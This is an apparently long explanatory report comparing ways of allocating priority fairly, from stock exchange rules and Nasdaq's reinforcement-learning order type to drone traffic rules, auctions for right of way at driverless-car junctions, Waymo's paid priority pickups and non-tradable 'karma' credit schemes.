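The duty comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. An exchange must allocate reasonable fees equitably, and its rules may not permit "unfair discrimination between customers, issuers, brokers, or dealers". It must file each rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and bears the burden of showing that the change is lawful. The filing requirement exposes private deals. In 2014 the New York Stock Exchange and its affiliates paid $4.5 million to settle charges that included renting out colocation on differing terms without an approved rule. In 2012 the exchange paid $5 million for sending price data to paying subscribers before sending it to the public feed.

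Once the cables inside the New Jersey data centre were equal, traders competed for speed on the connections outside it, so a rule covering only the inside cables would have been nearly worthless. The New York exchange's parent company sold microwave links from the data centre and argued that they were an ordinary telecoms business outside the SEC's authority. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit agreed with the SEC that the links were part of the exchange, so their terms needed approval too.

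Exchanges treat their members much less equally on fees than on cables. Most charge members lower fees as they trade more, so two brokers can send identical orders at the same moment and pay different amounts. Exchanges defend this as a bulk discount, like the railway's party ticket. The comparison is weak on cost, since an order from a busy broker is no cheaper to process than the same order from a quiet one. A better defence is that traders value a crowded market, so a firm that brings a lot of business makes the exchange more useful to everybody.

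An exchange also knows its members' trading volumes well enough to set a discount tier that only one or two of them will reach, much like the railway that had a special coal tariff for other railways. In 2023 the SEC proposed to ban volume-based prices on orders that brokers handle for customers, and to make exchanges disclose how many members qualified for each remaining tier. It did not adopt the proposal. So the law has done well at equalising speed among those who pay for it, but rather badly at equalising price.

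### Nasdaq's AI-driven order type

In September 2023 the SEC approved what Nasdaq (2023) called the first exchange order type powered by AI. It is for patient investors, such as pension funds, who worry that fast traders will exploit them just before a price moves. The order is hidden, trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and can trade only after a short holding period.

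The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023) explains why Nasdaq wanted software to set the wait, which was half a second in 2018 and 10 milliseconds from 2020. A long wait protects investors when prices are unstable but makes them miss trades when prices are calm. Nasdaq trained a model by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions in a simulation and adjusts according to the results. The 380 stocks in the simulation, out of 6,257, made up about two thirds of the volume in these orders. Every 30 seconds, the model examines 142 kinds of data on each stock and either keeps the wait the same or changes it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds, within a normal range of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds. If prices become extremely unstable, the wait jumps to 12 milliseconds.

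In simulation, the share of orders that were matched rose by 20.3 percent, and the average price movement against the investor after a trade fell by 11.4 percent.

The wait varies by stock and by time, but never by customer. A change also applies to orders that are already waiting, which protects their place in the queue. Suppose Ann's order arrives 0.1 milliseconds before the model cuts the wait from 2 milliseconds to 1.5, and Bob's arrives 0.1 milliseconds after. If Ann kept the old wait, she could trade 1.9 milliseconds after the change, but Bob could trade after 1.6 and would overtake her. Because the new wait applies to both, Ann can trade after 1.4 milliseconds and stays ahead of Bob.

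R. T. Leuchtkafer wrote four letters against the plan, objecting among other things that the model would be retrained every week, so the same order in the same market could get one wait in May and another in August. Leuchtkafer thought this looked like a broker using judgement, whereas an exchange is supposed to follow fixed rules. The SEC answered that the model's weights are set before each trading day and that the software cannot depart from them. It admitted that the model's full details are "not readily intelligible" and that nobody could predict a particular wait precisely.

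The SEC accepted a set of limits in place of an intelligible formula. Nasdaq may retrain the model on new data, but needs approval to change its inputs, the size and frequency of its steps, or the range of possible waits. It must discard a retrained version that performs worse than the current one, keep a copy of every version for inspection, and warn traders when it expects results to shift by 10 percent or more. This is a sensible way to regulate a model that no one can interpret, but it works because the output is a single number within a fixed range, and it would be harder to apply to an assistant that answers in sentences.

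To address discrimination, Nasdaq compared results under the old and new waits for the firms behind more than 95 percent of the activity. All of them gained, and no type or size of firm gained disproportionately. After Leuchtkafer asked about the remaining firms, Nasdaq tested them too and reported that their results varied more, but that each would have completed at least as many of its orders as under the old wait. The SEC found that the rule was not designed to permit unfair discrimination.

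The finding is based on Nasdaq's own simulations, and for the smallest firms the SEC cites only the share of orders completed, not price movement after the trade. The stakes were also low, because the order type is optional and accounted for about 0.12 percent of the value of American share trading in July 2023. A model that set the wait for every order on the exchange should face a stricter test.

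### Who gets the air first

Delivery drones need something like an intersection manager. Before take-off, an operator sends its planned route to a traffic service, which checks it against the routes other operators have reserved. If two routes overlap, one of the drones has to wait or fly around.

The European Union's rules are in Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023 in airspace that member states designate for them. Certified companies provide the traffic services there. They depend on common data about the airspace, and everyone entitled to that data must get it without discrimination, with the same quality and delay. Delay matters because a company that received the data a minute late would keep losing routes without ever being refused one. The providers must also handle traffic data without discriminating by sender, receiver or content, in wording very close to that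 of the net neutrality regulation.

The regulation leaves providers almost no room for commercial preference when they authorise flights. Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, go first, and providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive, so they cannot sell faster service. National authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency certify the providers and can withdraw their certificates. However, member states have been slow to designate airspace, so the rule has hardly been tested in the crowded conditions it was written for.

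Serving requests in order of arrival favours companies that can plan ahead. A parcel company that knows its routes the night before can reserve them at six in the morning, while a restaurant learns its customer's address ten minutes before the food is ready. If both want the same corridor at noon, the parcel company always gets it, even though the two drones take up the same space. Researchers have begun to study such effects, and CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* describes a project for American regulators that simulated ways to keep prioritisation equitable.

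The United States has no final rule yet. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed regulations for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight (Part 108) and for the companies that supply them with traffic services (Part 146). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final Part 108 rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was legally due by 7 December.

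Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains that Part 146 would require the FAA to certify each provider and authorise each of its services, with requirements scaled to the risk. A provider could pass this safety test and still reserve the best routes for its parent company's drones, unless the final rule or the FAA's conditions forbid it. This is a practical risk, since Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM* already discusses what happens if providers are themselves drone operators.

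Even Part 146 may not survive. In July 2026 Lint, who works for SkyGrid, a Boeing company that hopes to provide such services, warned against dropping it. His best example was a trial near Dallas in which two competing delivery companies, Wing and Flytrex, flew 8,000 overlapping flights without a conflict by exchanging flight plans under a common industry standard. Neither company controlled the other's access to the airspace, which left much less opportunity for favouritism. Lint sees the trial as a reason to write the arrangement into law, but it also suggests that two companies with plenty of airspace can cooperate without a law.

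Under the American proposal, the FAA would give drones a presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft would keep priority near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A drone cannot easily avoid an aircraft it cannot detect, so aircraft that do not broadcast pose a greater risk, and treating them differently may well be lawful. But owners of old aeroplanes who have never needed the broadcasting equipment would have to buy it or give way to drones. After objections, the FAA reopened the question for public comment in January 2026.

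### Why some rules held and others did not

The equal-treatment rules that held up are the ones an outsider could check, for example by measuring whether two cables are the same length or using timestamps to see which flight request came first. The American ban on ranking flights by factors "indirectly" related to an airline's identity was harder to check because regulators had to judge each new criterion, and they needed years to make one such judgement. Europe's annex applied the same principle but set a fixed order for listing flights, which made compliance easier to check.

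Companies mostly evaded these rules by acting just outside what they covered. Airlines paid the travel agents who read the neutral booking screens, and traders bought microwave links for the route beyond the exchanges' equal-length cables. Exchanges kept the order queue impartial but favoured some customers through their fees. A city that regulated only its junction software should expect similar evasion, perhaps through the navigation apps that send cars to the junction.

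Bans on paid priority do not explain the pattern. The 1984 rules barred airline reservation systems from selling places on the main display, but the airlines that owned the systems still had flights to sell, so they kept favoring them in subtler ways. Priority is for sale in both spectrum and stock trading, but the two differ in who keeps the money. Stock exchanges collect colocation rent from the firms whose orders they rank, and they have had repeated disputes over fees and private terms. Spectrum administrators get none of the money from priority auctions, and their decisions have caused little public complaint.

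That single comparison favours neutral administration. But much of the radio band is still uncrowded outside the cities, so an administrator there can easily be fair because there is room for everyone. Users would also struggle to notice favouritism between two free channels, which may partly explain the lack of complaints. Sabre's treatment of American Airlines in 2011 is another reason for caution, because Sabre owned no airline by then but still had a reason to push one down its list.

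## Should driverless cars be able to buy right of way?

The case for letting driverless cars buy right of way is weak at ordinary junctions. In three of four simulated cities, better traffic software saved drivers far more time than bidding did, and bidding can increase the average delay in heavy traffic. Toll lanes have worked better, but drivers who don't pay can still use the free lanes beside them, whereas everyone at a junction needs the same stretch of road. No road authority seems to sell priority at junctions yet, although one robotaxi company now sells some customers an earlier pickup.

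### How a car reserves its path

In Dresner and Stone's system, a car requests a slot by sending the intersection manager its arrival time, speed, lane and intended turn. The manager treats the junction as a grid of small squares and reserves the ones the car will cover at each moment. Cars whose paths don't conflict can cross together, and no car has to wait at a red light when there is no cross traffic.

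In the original version, the first request to arrive wins. Vasirani and Ossowski, in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, point out that if one car's path conflicts with those of ten others that don't conflict with each other, and its request arrives first, the ten must wait for it. A car can also reserve a slot before the car in front has one, and then neither can move. To deal with this, the manager ignores requests from cars further back than the last car it refused in that lane. A car stopped at the line therefore gets through eventually, which Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat as a basic requirement of any such system.

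Some good reasons to depart from order of arrival have nothing to do with money. A fair test of an auction therefore has to compare it with a well-run junction that charges nothing, as well as with first come, first served.

### Bidding at a stop sign

*Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) proposes an auction that could run at stop signs, traffic lights or reservation junctions. In its stop-sign example, four cars are each at the front of a lane, and only one can cross at a time. Drivers further back may also bid for the car at the front of their lane, since they can't move until it does.

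Car B bids 30 cents for right of way, and car G, waiting behind B, adds 20. Their total of 50 cents beats the next-highest total, the 40 cents bid for car E, so B wins. Under the rules of this second-price auction, B and G pay the runner-up's total of 40 cents, split in proportion to their bids. B offered 60 percent of the winning total, so it pays 24 cents, and G pays the other 16. Because the winners' bill depends on what the losers offered, bidders have little reason to bid less than the crossing is worth to them.

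G has paid 16 cents to move up one place and must now bid again. If richer drivers keep arriving in the other lanes, G can lose round after round and get nothing for the money.

At traffic lights, drivers bid for a phase, a fixed period of green for movements that don't conflict with each other. At a reservation junction, the manager admits one car per round, but the price depends only on bids from drivers whom the winner delays.

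A program called a wallet agent bids at each junction so that the passenger doesn't have to. Carlino and colleagues tried three kinds. A free-rider wallet never bids. A static wallet always bids the same amount, and a city could give an ambulance one with a very high bid. A "fair" wallet divides the trip's remaining budget by the number of junctions left. With $3 and ten junctions to go, it bids 30 cents. If it wins and pays 24 cents, it has $2.76 for nine junctions and bids almost 31 cents at the next. Its bids rise towards the end of the trip, although the passenger is in no greater hurry.

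The last component is a "system wallet", which multiplies some bids to keep traffic moving. One multiplier equals the number of seconds a car has been stuck. The system first adds one cent to the bid, because multiplying zero would still give zero. A car with no bid therefore counts as a 45-cent bid after 45 seconds and beats an unassisted bid of 40 cents. Other multipliers favour cars heading for emptier roads, cars whose departure would unblock others, and cars whose paths fit with those already crossing. A large enough bid can still outweigh all of these multipliers.

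### Four simulated cities

Carlino and colleagues ran the auctions on street maps of Austin, Baton Rouge, San Francisco and Seattle. In each run, 30,000 drivers with random budgets of 0 to 500 cents set out over three hours, travelling between random points. The researchers compared the auction with first come, first served and with an "equal" ordering, which gave every driver's demand the same weight, so the choice with more cars behind it won. The table gives mean trip times in seconds over three runs.

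| City | First come | Equal | Auction | Equal, with system bids | Auction, with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

In Seattle, the auction cut the average trip from 4,713 seconds to 2,666. Equal ordering alone cut it to 2,926, so about seven eighths of the gain did not require payment. In Baton Rouge, the auction made trips longer, at 1,821 seconds compared with 1,599.

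A better comparison is between the best auction and the best free ordering in each city. By that measure, bidding saved about 9 percent in Seattle, 8 percent in Austin, 1 percent in San Francisco and almost nothing in Baton Rouge. Austin is the only city where bidding contributed more than the free improvements did, and its results varied considerably between runs. Carlino and colleagues set the multipliers by hand and say that firmer conclusions need more trials.

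Bidding made a much bigger difference to who arrived first. Carlino and colleagues averaged the trip times with each driver weighted by budget. For the Seattle auction without system bids, the weighted average was 2,497 seconds, 169 seconds less than the unweighted average. If the advantage grew steadily with budget, drivers with $5 arrived about 17 minutes before drivers with nothing, on trips that averaged 44 minutes. On the same assumption, drivers with nothing took about four minutes longer than they would have under equal ordering. In Baton Rouge, system bids removed almost all of the advantage, so bidders there got little for their money.

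The simulation also can't show that priority went to people in a hurry, because it assigned budgets at random, regardless of how urgent each trip was.

### Prices on the roads of Madrid

In Vasirani and Ossowski's auction, cars bid for bundles of squares and times at a reservation junction, and winners pay what they bid. At a single junction, high bidders had about 30 percent less delay than low bidders. Average delay was roughly the same as under first come, first served in light traffic, but in heavy traffic it was clearly higher, and the manager refused up to four times as many requests. Because the manager tried to maximize the total value of the winning bids, one large bid could beat several small ones from cars that could have crossed together, which brings back the problem of ten cars waiting for one.

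Bids above about $10 bought little further improvement. A rich passenger's car still has to queue behind the cars in front of it.

Vasirani and Ossowski simulated a whole network, with about 11,000 cars in a morning peak on a simplified map of Madrid. Each junction also set a minimum price that rose with demand. Cars that bid between $1.50 and $2 took 58 percent longer than they would have on an empty road, and cars that bid under 50 cents took 114 percent longer. Compared with first come, first served, the average trip was faster on 30 of the 42 routes, by more than half on a few, and slower on the other 12, by up to 28 percent.

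The first-come runs are a weak comparison for the auction, because every car in them took the shortest route, however congested it was. In the priced runs, rising prices moved cars onto quieter roads, which a navigation app does without charging drivers. Vasirani and Ossowski also ran the changing prices without the auction, and average travel times were slightly lower still. In Madrid, the auction itself therefore shortened high bidders' trips but slightly lengthened the average trip.

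They defend this in a footnote, arguing that rich drivers would contribute more to maintaining and extending the roads. Like any revenue from priority, that money helps only if it adds to what would otherwise be spent on roads.

### Whether the bids can be honest

An auction can put the most urgent trips first only if people bid what avoiding delay is worth to them. When winners pay their own bids, as in Madrid, everyone has a reason to bid less. The second-price rule removes that reason in a single round with a fixed set of bidders, but cars keep arriving at a real junction. Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) showed in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* that payments calculated only from the cars already present can reward a driver for bidding too low. They propose charging each driver for the delay they are expected to cause others, including those who have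 yet to arrive. This would require data on how often cars arrive and what people usually bid. Rey and colleagues compare seven auction designs and list their own as truthful and efficient but taking no account of fairness.

Newer designs are meant to reduce the disadvantage to people who bid little. In Lin and Jabari (2020), *Pay for Intersection Priority*, winners pay the losers directly. In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), cars bid for traffic-light phases and adjust their bids according to how long they have waited. This design assumes that each user's value of time is known, but finding that out is the hardest part.

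Fleets would be a problem for most of these schemes. In the stop-sign example, if one robotaxi company owned all the cars bidding for B and E, it could withhold E's bids. B's bidders would then pay only what the third-placed lane had offered. A company with many cars in a city could do this repeatedly, but a private owner with one car could not do it at all.

### Making way for the wealthy

In *Make way for the wealthy?*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2020) object to any sale of right of way to driverless cars. They start from the common forecast that most people will stop owning cars and buy trips from driverless fleets instead. A fleet could then charge more for a quicker trip and deliver it by bidding for priority at junctions, sending cheaper trips along worse routes, or making one car pull over to let another pass.

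Their first objection is about status. They argue that drivers of expensive cars and old wrecks have until now been equals on the road, bound by the same rules. If your car pulled over whenever somebody richer came up behind, you would be reminded daily of your place. They compare this with feudal Japan, where commoners had to step aside for a lord's procession or risk a beating. They also cite modern research linking visible inequality on aeroplanes to air rage.

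This seems right about cars that pull over, but much less so about junctions, where a passenger whose car pauses can't tell whether it is waiting for a higher bidder, a cyclist or an ambulance. Sparrow and Howard anticipate this, and their second objection is to hidden privilege, because voters can't judge a transport policy if software shapes every journey and no road user experiences the full result. The two objections are in tension, since hiding the privilege spares people's feelings but makes it harder to debate. A city could answer much of the second objection by publishing average waits by price paid and by neighbourhood, without showing which cars had paid.

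Their third objection is that a public space would in effect become private. If most people can use the roads only through a contract with one of a few fleets, those companies decide who gets where and when. The system would work badly if owners of private cars could stay out, but if the law made them join, they would have to give way too. This is a serious worry, though it is mainly about who runs the market. A city that ran the junctions itself would avoid much of it.

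Sparrow and Howard go further and argue that mobility resembles goods that societies refuse to sell, such as votes, because people need to be in particular places to work and take part in politics. They would consider the added inequality an affront to equal opportunity even if the poor had better access to the roads than before. But many people who are late for a shift would surely accept the added inequality in exchange for better access.

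They also list precedents that count against their argument, including toll roads, congestion charges and first-class air travel, and reply that road charges are often unpopular. That is true at least before the charges begin. Most people in Stockholm opposed the city's congestion charge before a trial in 2006, but a narrow majority of city voters chose to keep it afterwards.

### Who uses toll lanes, and who gains

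The closest precedent is the high-occupancy toll lane, which carpools can use free or at a discount and other drivers can pay to use. In 1995 California opened express toll lanes on State Route 91 in Orange County, with tolls that varied by time of day. Edward Sullivan, who surveyed drivers there for the state, found users at every income level, but people with high incomes used them considerably more often. Many drivers paid only on some days.

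Antonio Bento, Kevin Roth and Andrew Waxman studied toll lanes on Interstate 10 in Los Angeles and concluded that drivers paid mostly to avoid being late on a particular day, and much less for the minutes saved. This suggests that willingness to pay partly reflects how urgent a trip is. It supports selling priority better than the junction simulations do, because these drivers were spending their own money on real trips. Income still affects who gets priority, though, and urgent trips by people who can't afford the toll don't appear in the data.

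Whether non-payers gain depends largely on whether the toll lane is new or converted from an existing lane. The Orange County lanes were new, so every car that moved into them left more room in the free ones. Georgia converted a carpool lane on Interstate 85 in 2011, and cars with two people, which had used it free, had to pay or leave. Jonathan Hall has shown in a model that tolling some existing lanes can help everyone, even before the revenue is spent. He argues that a badly jammed motorway carries fewer cars per hour than a flowing one, so keeping part of it moving raises the total. Vasirani and Ossowski's single-junction auction had the opposite effect in heavy traffic.

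Whether tolls are fair to poorer people also depends on how the road would otherwise be funded. Lisa Schweitzer and Brian Taylor compared the Orange County tolls with paying for the same road through the local sales tax. Poorer drivers who used the lanes would have saved money under the tax, but poorer residents as a group would have paid more, because many of them rarely drove there and would still have paid the tax.

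This evidence supports charging for a separate lane, especially a new one, when there is a free lane next to it, but gives little support for charging at a junction that people have to cross to get home.

### What Spanish law would require

Santos and colleagues compared eight features of the Madrid design with Spanish law. Three already comply: requiring cars to request slots, allocating the slots by sealed bids, and letting a private contractor make a profit. Two more would need new traffic legislation, because the law that the researchers examined, most of it from 2019 or earlier, did not provide for fully driverless cars or for software that directs them. Because Spanish and European traffic rules stem from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, Santos and colleagues would like countries to agree on common rules for such junctions, as they did for traffic lights.

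As designed, the system fails on the other three features. It has no price ceiling, it doesn't coordinate between junctions, and it lets nobody cross without paying at least the current minimum price. The last failing matters most, because Spanish law ties driving on public roads to freedom of movement, so even a lawful toll must leave a free way through or around. Santos and colleagues would let any car cross free after a certain wait, and would tell passengers how long that wait was.

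The proposal doesn't specify how long a car that doesn't pay should have to wait for a free crossing. Few people will pay if the wait is 30 seconds, but a wait of 20 minutes would leave the right to free passage with little practical use.

Their price cap has a similar gap. They would cap the minimum price and temporarily close a junction to new reservations once the price reached the cap. But drivers bid above the minimum, so the cap would not limit what the winner pays. If the cap covered bids too, many drivers at rush hour would bid the maximum, and the junction would need another way to choose between them, such as order of arrival.

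The Madrid design also makes no exception for ambulances, which would have to outbid everyone else. Santos and colleagues would let emergency vehicles through first and free of charge. They also suggest discounts for disabled drivers, full cars and low-emission cars, and a monthly or yearly limit on each driver's reservations. These changes are sensible, but each replaces a bid with a public authority's decision about whose trip should get priority.

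European Union law allows member states to charge for roads as long as they don't discriminate. Santos and colleagues cite a 2019 case that Austria brought against Germany, which resembles railway disputes of the 1880s. Germany planned to charge all car drivers for using its motorways while cutting vehicle tax for owners of German-registered cars by at least as much, so in practice only drivers from abroad would have borne the charge. The Court of Justice held that this was discrimination by nationality. The arrangement would be much the same if a junction charged every fleet the same price and quietly refunded one of them.

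### What companies and cities sell in 2026

In June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced a membership called Premier in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Waymo, 2026). It costs $29.99 a month and lets members "skip the line" when they request a car. Members get priority in the queue for a vehicle but no advantage on the road, where their cars obey the same traffic lights as any other. Lyft has sold faster pickups with human drivers for several years.

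Premier's price is public, but it is not quite a service tier in the sense used here, because customers can join only if Waymo invites them. Waymo could invite only one of two people who live in the same street and use it equally often. When the Supreme Court upheld the railways' party ticket in 1892, it mattered that any group could buy one.

Members also get 10 percent of their fares back as credit, and more at busy times. Someone who spends $300 a month recovers the whole fee and gets priority at no net cost, so for Waymo's heaviest users the scheme works more like a bulk discount. When cars are scarce, the scheme makes occasional riders wait longer, and Waymo has not published how much longer.

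Waymo's permits do not seem to forbid any of this. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in August that California's Public Utilities Commission had approved service across the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento and from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The state's motor vehicle department had already approved the same areas. The commission's rules for driverless taxis, adopted in 2020, require a passenger safety plan and regular data on matters such as wheelchair-accessible trips and service in disadvantaged communities. These are mostly reporting duties, and they don't set the order in which a company picks people up.

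An older law might prohibit robotaxi companies from selling priority pickups. Since the nineteenth century, California's Civil Code has defined anyone who offers to carry the public as a common carrier, and has barred common carriers from preferring one person over another in time or price. Read literally, that rules out selling a place at the front of the queue. A court would first have to decide whether the law applies to robotaxi companies, and it might well read the law less literally because carriers have long sold first-class tickets. Nobody appears to have tested the law against a priority pickup.

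According to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*, California ride-hail drivers and local officials have asked the state commission to let local leaders regulate driverless cars. A city would have more reason than a state commission to care which neighbourhoods wait longest, but a fleet operating in ten cities could then face ten different queueing rules.

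Road authorities give some vehicles priority at junctions. Many traffic lights turn green early for an approaching fire engine or stay green for a late bus, and the operator pays nothing for each crossing. In 2005, the US Congress made it a crime to sell the transmitters that trigger these changes to anyone outside emergency, transit and similar public services. The law stops private drivers from buying a device to control the lights, but it wouldn't stop a city from auctioning green lights through its own equipment.

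## Is there a fairer way to share out priority than selling it?

A credit system is probably fairer for people who use the same road regularly. They earn credits by letting others go first and use them to get priority later, but can't buy them with money. In simulations, such credits put urgent trips first about as well as a toll does, without favouring people on high incomes. They suit visitors badly, and don't seem to have been tried on any road. At an ordinary junction, letting vehicles go in order of arrival, with exceptions for ambulances and buses, is simpler and easier to defend in law.

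### How a karma economy works

In a karma economy, people earn non-tradable credits by giving way and spend them to go first. Everyone starts with the same number of credits. When two cars need the same slot, each bids some of its credits and the higher bidder goes first. The winner's bid then goes to other users, so the total number of credits stays the same.

Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, applied this idea to driverless cars at junctions. Drivers rarely meet the same stranger twice, so they normally get nothing in return for giving way. With credits, a driver who yields to one stranger can go ahead of another later. The winning bidder gives credits directly to the other car. Censi and colleagues calculated how selfish cars would bid and found that total delay, weighted by urgency, came close to the minimum. A central controller could reach that minimum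 only if it knew how urgent every trip was. The result was worse when the cars gave little weight to future trips.

Suppose two commuters, Mia and Tom, want the same fast slot on four mornings. The slot is worth 1 point to each on an ordinary day and 5 points on an urgent one. Each starts with 4 credits and bids 1 on ordinary days and 3 on the urgent day, or whatever they have left if that is less. The winning bid goes to the loser, and a coin toss settles ties.

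| Day | Who is in a hurry | Mia bids | Tom bids | Who gets the slot | Mia's credits afterwards | Tom's credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 1 | 1 | Mia (toss) | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Mia | 3 | 1 | Mia | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | Tom | 0 | 3 | Tom | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | Nobody | 1 | 1 | Tom (toss) | 4 | 4 |

Each gets the slot twice, including once for the urgent trip, and scores 6 points. If they tossed a coin every morning, each would still average two slots but only 4 points, because they would lose the toss for the urgent trip half the time.

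Mia could bluff by bidding 3 on day 1 as well. That would guarantee her a slot she otherwise had an even chance of winning, gaining her half a point on average. But she would have only 1 credit left for her urgent trip and would tie with Tom, losing her 2.5 points on average. Bluffing stops losing points when the scheme is about to end. If day 4 were the last day, leftover credits would be worthless, so both would bid everything they had.

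### The priority-lane proposal

Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, propose such credits for roads, electricity and other shared services. In their version, every winner pays the lowest winning bid. At the end of each day, the operator shares out the credits collected among all users, normally equally.

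A 1980 theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland applies to decisions that people make once and without money. If a rule never gives anyone a reason to lie, and always helps someone when it can do so without making anyone else worse off, it must amount to picking people at random and giving them what they want. A lottery is therefore about the best that a city can do if it treats each morning separately and won't charge.

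Repeating the allocation can give drivers a reason to be honest about urgency. In their simplest example, a lane has room for half of the drivers on each of two days, and every driver has one token and an even chance of being in a hurry on either day. A driver with an ordinary trip today would gain 1 by using the token. If the driver saves it, the worst case is that everyone else does too, which leaves an even chance of a place tomorrow. If an urgent trip is worth U, tomorrow's trip is worth (1 + U)/2 on average, so the saved token is worth (1 + U)/4. That is more than 1 when U is above 3, so saving the token is then the best choice whatever other drivers do. If U is smaller, saving it is still the best choice as long as the others are honest.

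Their main example, a highway with a priority lane, comes from an earlier simulation. In *CARMA*, Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022) modelled 9,000 commuters who pass through one bottleneck every morning. A fifth of the capacity is a priority lane without a queue, and drivers bid credits to enter it. When each driver was in a hurry one day in five, the scheme cut average queueing by 20 percent and the cost of travel, weighted by urgency, by 30 percent. The best possible toll on the lane did about equally well.

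Bidding accounts for only part of this improvement. Queueing falls because a fifth of the cars now use a lane without a queue, whoever is in them, so a lottery for places in the lane would reduce queueing just as much. But on the model's figures, a lottery would lower the cost of travel by only about 10 percent. The rest of the improvement comes from giving the lane to people on their urgent days.

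Credits and tolls differ most in who benefits. In a second simulation, a fifth of the drivers had high incomes and would pay six times as much as the others to save a minute. Under the toll, the high-income drivers filled the priority lane and never queued, while low-income drivers queued for 37 minutes on average, the same as with no scheme. With credits, both groups queued for about 30 minutes.

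The 2025 paper also compares drivers who have the same average urgency but are in a hurry at different times. Those with a very urgent trip one day in eight give up most of their share of the less popular departure times and get more of the best ones. Drivers who are equally hurried every day get more of the less popular times. A rule that always gave priority to the most urgent trips would shut this second group out of the lane completely.

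These results assume many drivers who plan far ahead, and bids that stay steady from day to day. They also assume that one driver's urgency is unrelated to another's, an assumption that would fail on the morning of a school exam. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of users have no stable set of bids, and that people might change how often they are in a hurry once the scheme exists.

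### Evidence from people and food banks

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested whether beginners could manage the bidding. They recruited 400 people online, put them in groups of 20 and paired them at random for 50 rounds. Winning a round earned more points if the software had marked it as urgent for that player. About 90 percent of the players did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped taking part. Players bid too much in rounds that weren't urgent, so they gained less than the theory predicts, but even those whose bids were off by about three credits on average still gained. The results are more encouraging about people's ability to bid than about how the system would work in traffic, because the software decided what was urgent and players faced no real delays.

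The closest real example is Feeding America, a network of American food banks. Its members bid "shares" for donated food, and at the end of each day the network redistributes the spent shares in proportion to how many clients each member serves. According to Elokda and colleagues, the food banks consider the system fair and save most of their shares for times when other donations are scarce. This system is much easier to run than a similar one for drivers would be, because the network knows all its members and can check how many people they serve.

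### Priority levels instead of bids

Miloš Mladenović and Tristram McPherson proposed using credits to share out priority at junctions in a 2015 paper, which Atlas of Science's *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?* summarises. Passengers choose a priority level for each trip and gain or lose credits depending on the level. Everyone starts with the same number of credits and follows the same rules. This is easier to understand than bidding, but someone has to decide how many credits passengers gain or lose at each level, whereas bids adjust to demand automatically.

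Their example is a passenger with a broken leg on the way to hospital, whom Bill Gates could always outbid in a money auction. Credits take away Gates's advantage, but an injured passenger who spent all their credits last week would still have to wait behind holidaymakers with full accounts, so medical emergencies need a separate rule.

### Paying the people who wait

Lin and Jabari's scheme still uses payments for priority but changes who receives them. Each car sends the junction's controller an estimate of how much a minute of delay would cost its passengers. When the controller switches to a better crossing order, passengers whose cars gain time pay those whose cars lose it.

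Suppose a new order would save Mia 30 seconds, worth 60 cents to her, and delay Tom by 30 seconds, worth 20 cents to him. The switch would create a net gain of 40 cents. Lin and Jabari's formula gives each side what it could have secured without a deal, plus half of the gain. If the old order would remain without a deal, Mia pays Tom 40 cents and both are 20 cents better off.

In simulations, most users did better than under the alternatives, and the scheme discouraged lying about the cost of delay. It also weakens the motive for self-preferencing. If the operator owned a fleet of robotaxis, the robotaxis would have to pay the cars they delayed, including competitors' cars, instead of paying their own parent company.

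Richer passengers would still go first more often. Some poorer passengers might be glad of the money, but 40 cents is little help to someone who is late for a shift. Cars outside the scheme do worst, because the controller values their time at zero. A controller that minimises the total cost of delay could keep moving them back without anyone having to compensate them.

### Arrival order, lotteries and need

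Giving priority by order of arrival requires no accounts or claims, so there is little to abuse. But it ignores urgency, and in the junction simulations described earlier it sometimes wasted a lot of time.

A lottery ignores urgency too, and a few people will have long runs of bad luck. With a 50% chance of priority each morning, about one commuter in 32 would lose all five days of a working week. A city could give losers better odds the next day, which would resemble a karma economy without bids.

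Priority by need takes urgency into account, but only when someone can verify it. A dispatch record shows that an ambulance is on a call, and a transport authority knows where its buses are. Delaying a car with one occupant by 20 seconds to save 20 seconds for a bus with 40 passengers is an easy decision. But a junction's control system can't check in a few seconds whether the passenger in a private car has a broken leg.

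### Writing fairness into the junction's software

Engineers have also tried to make junctions fairer without asking drivers to trade anything. How much delay this adds depends on how they define fairness and what they compare it with.

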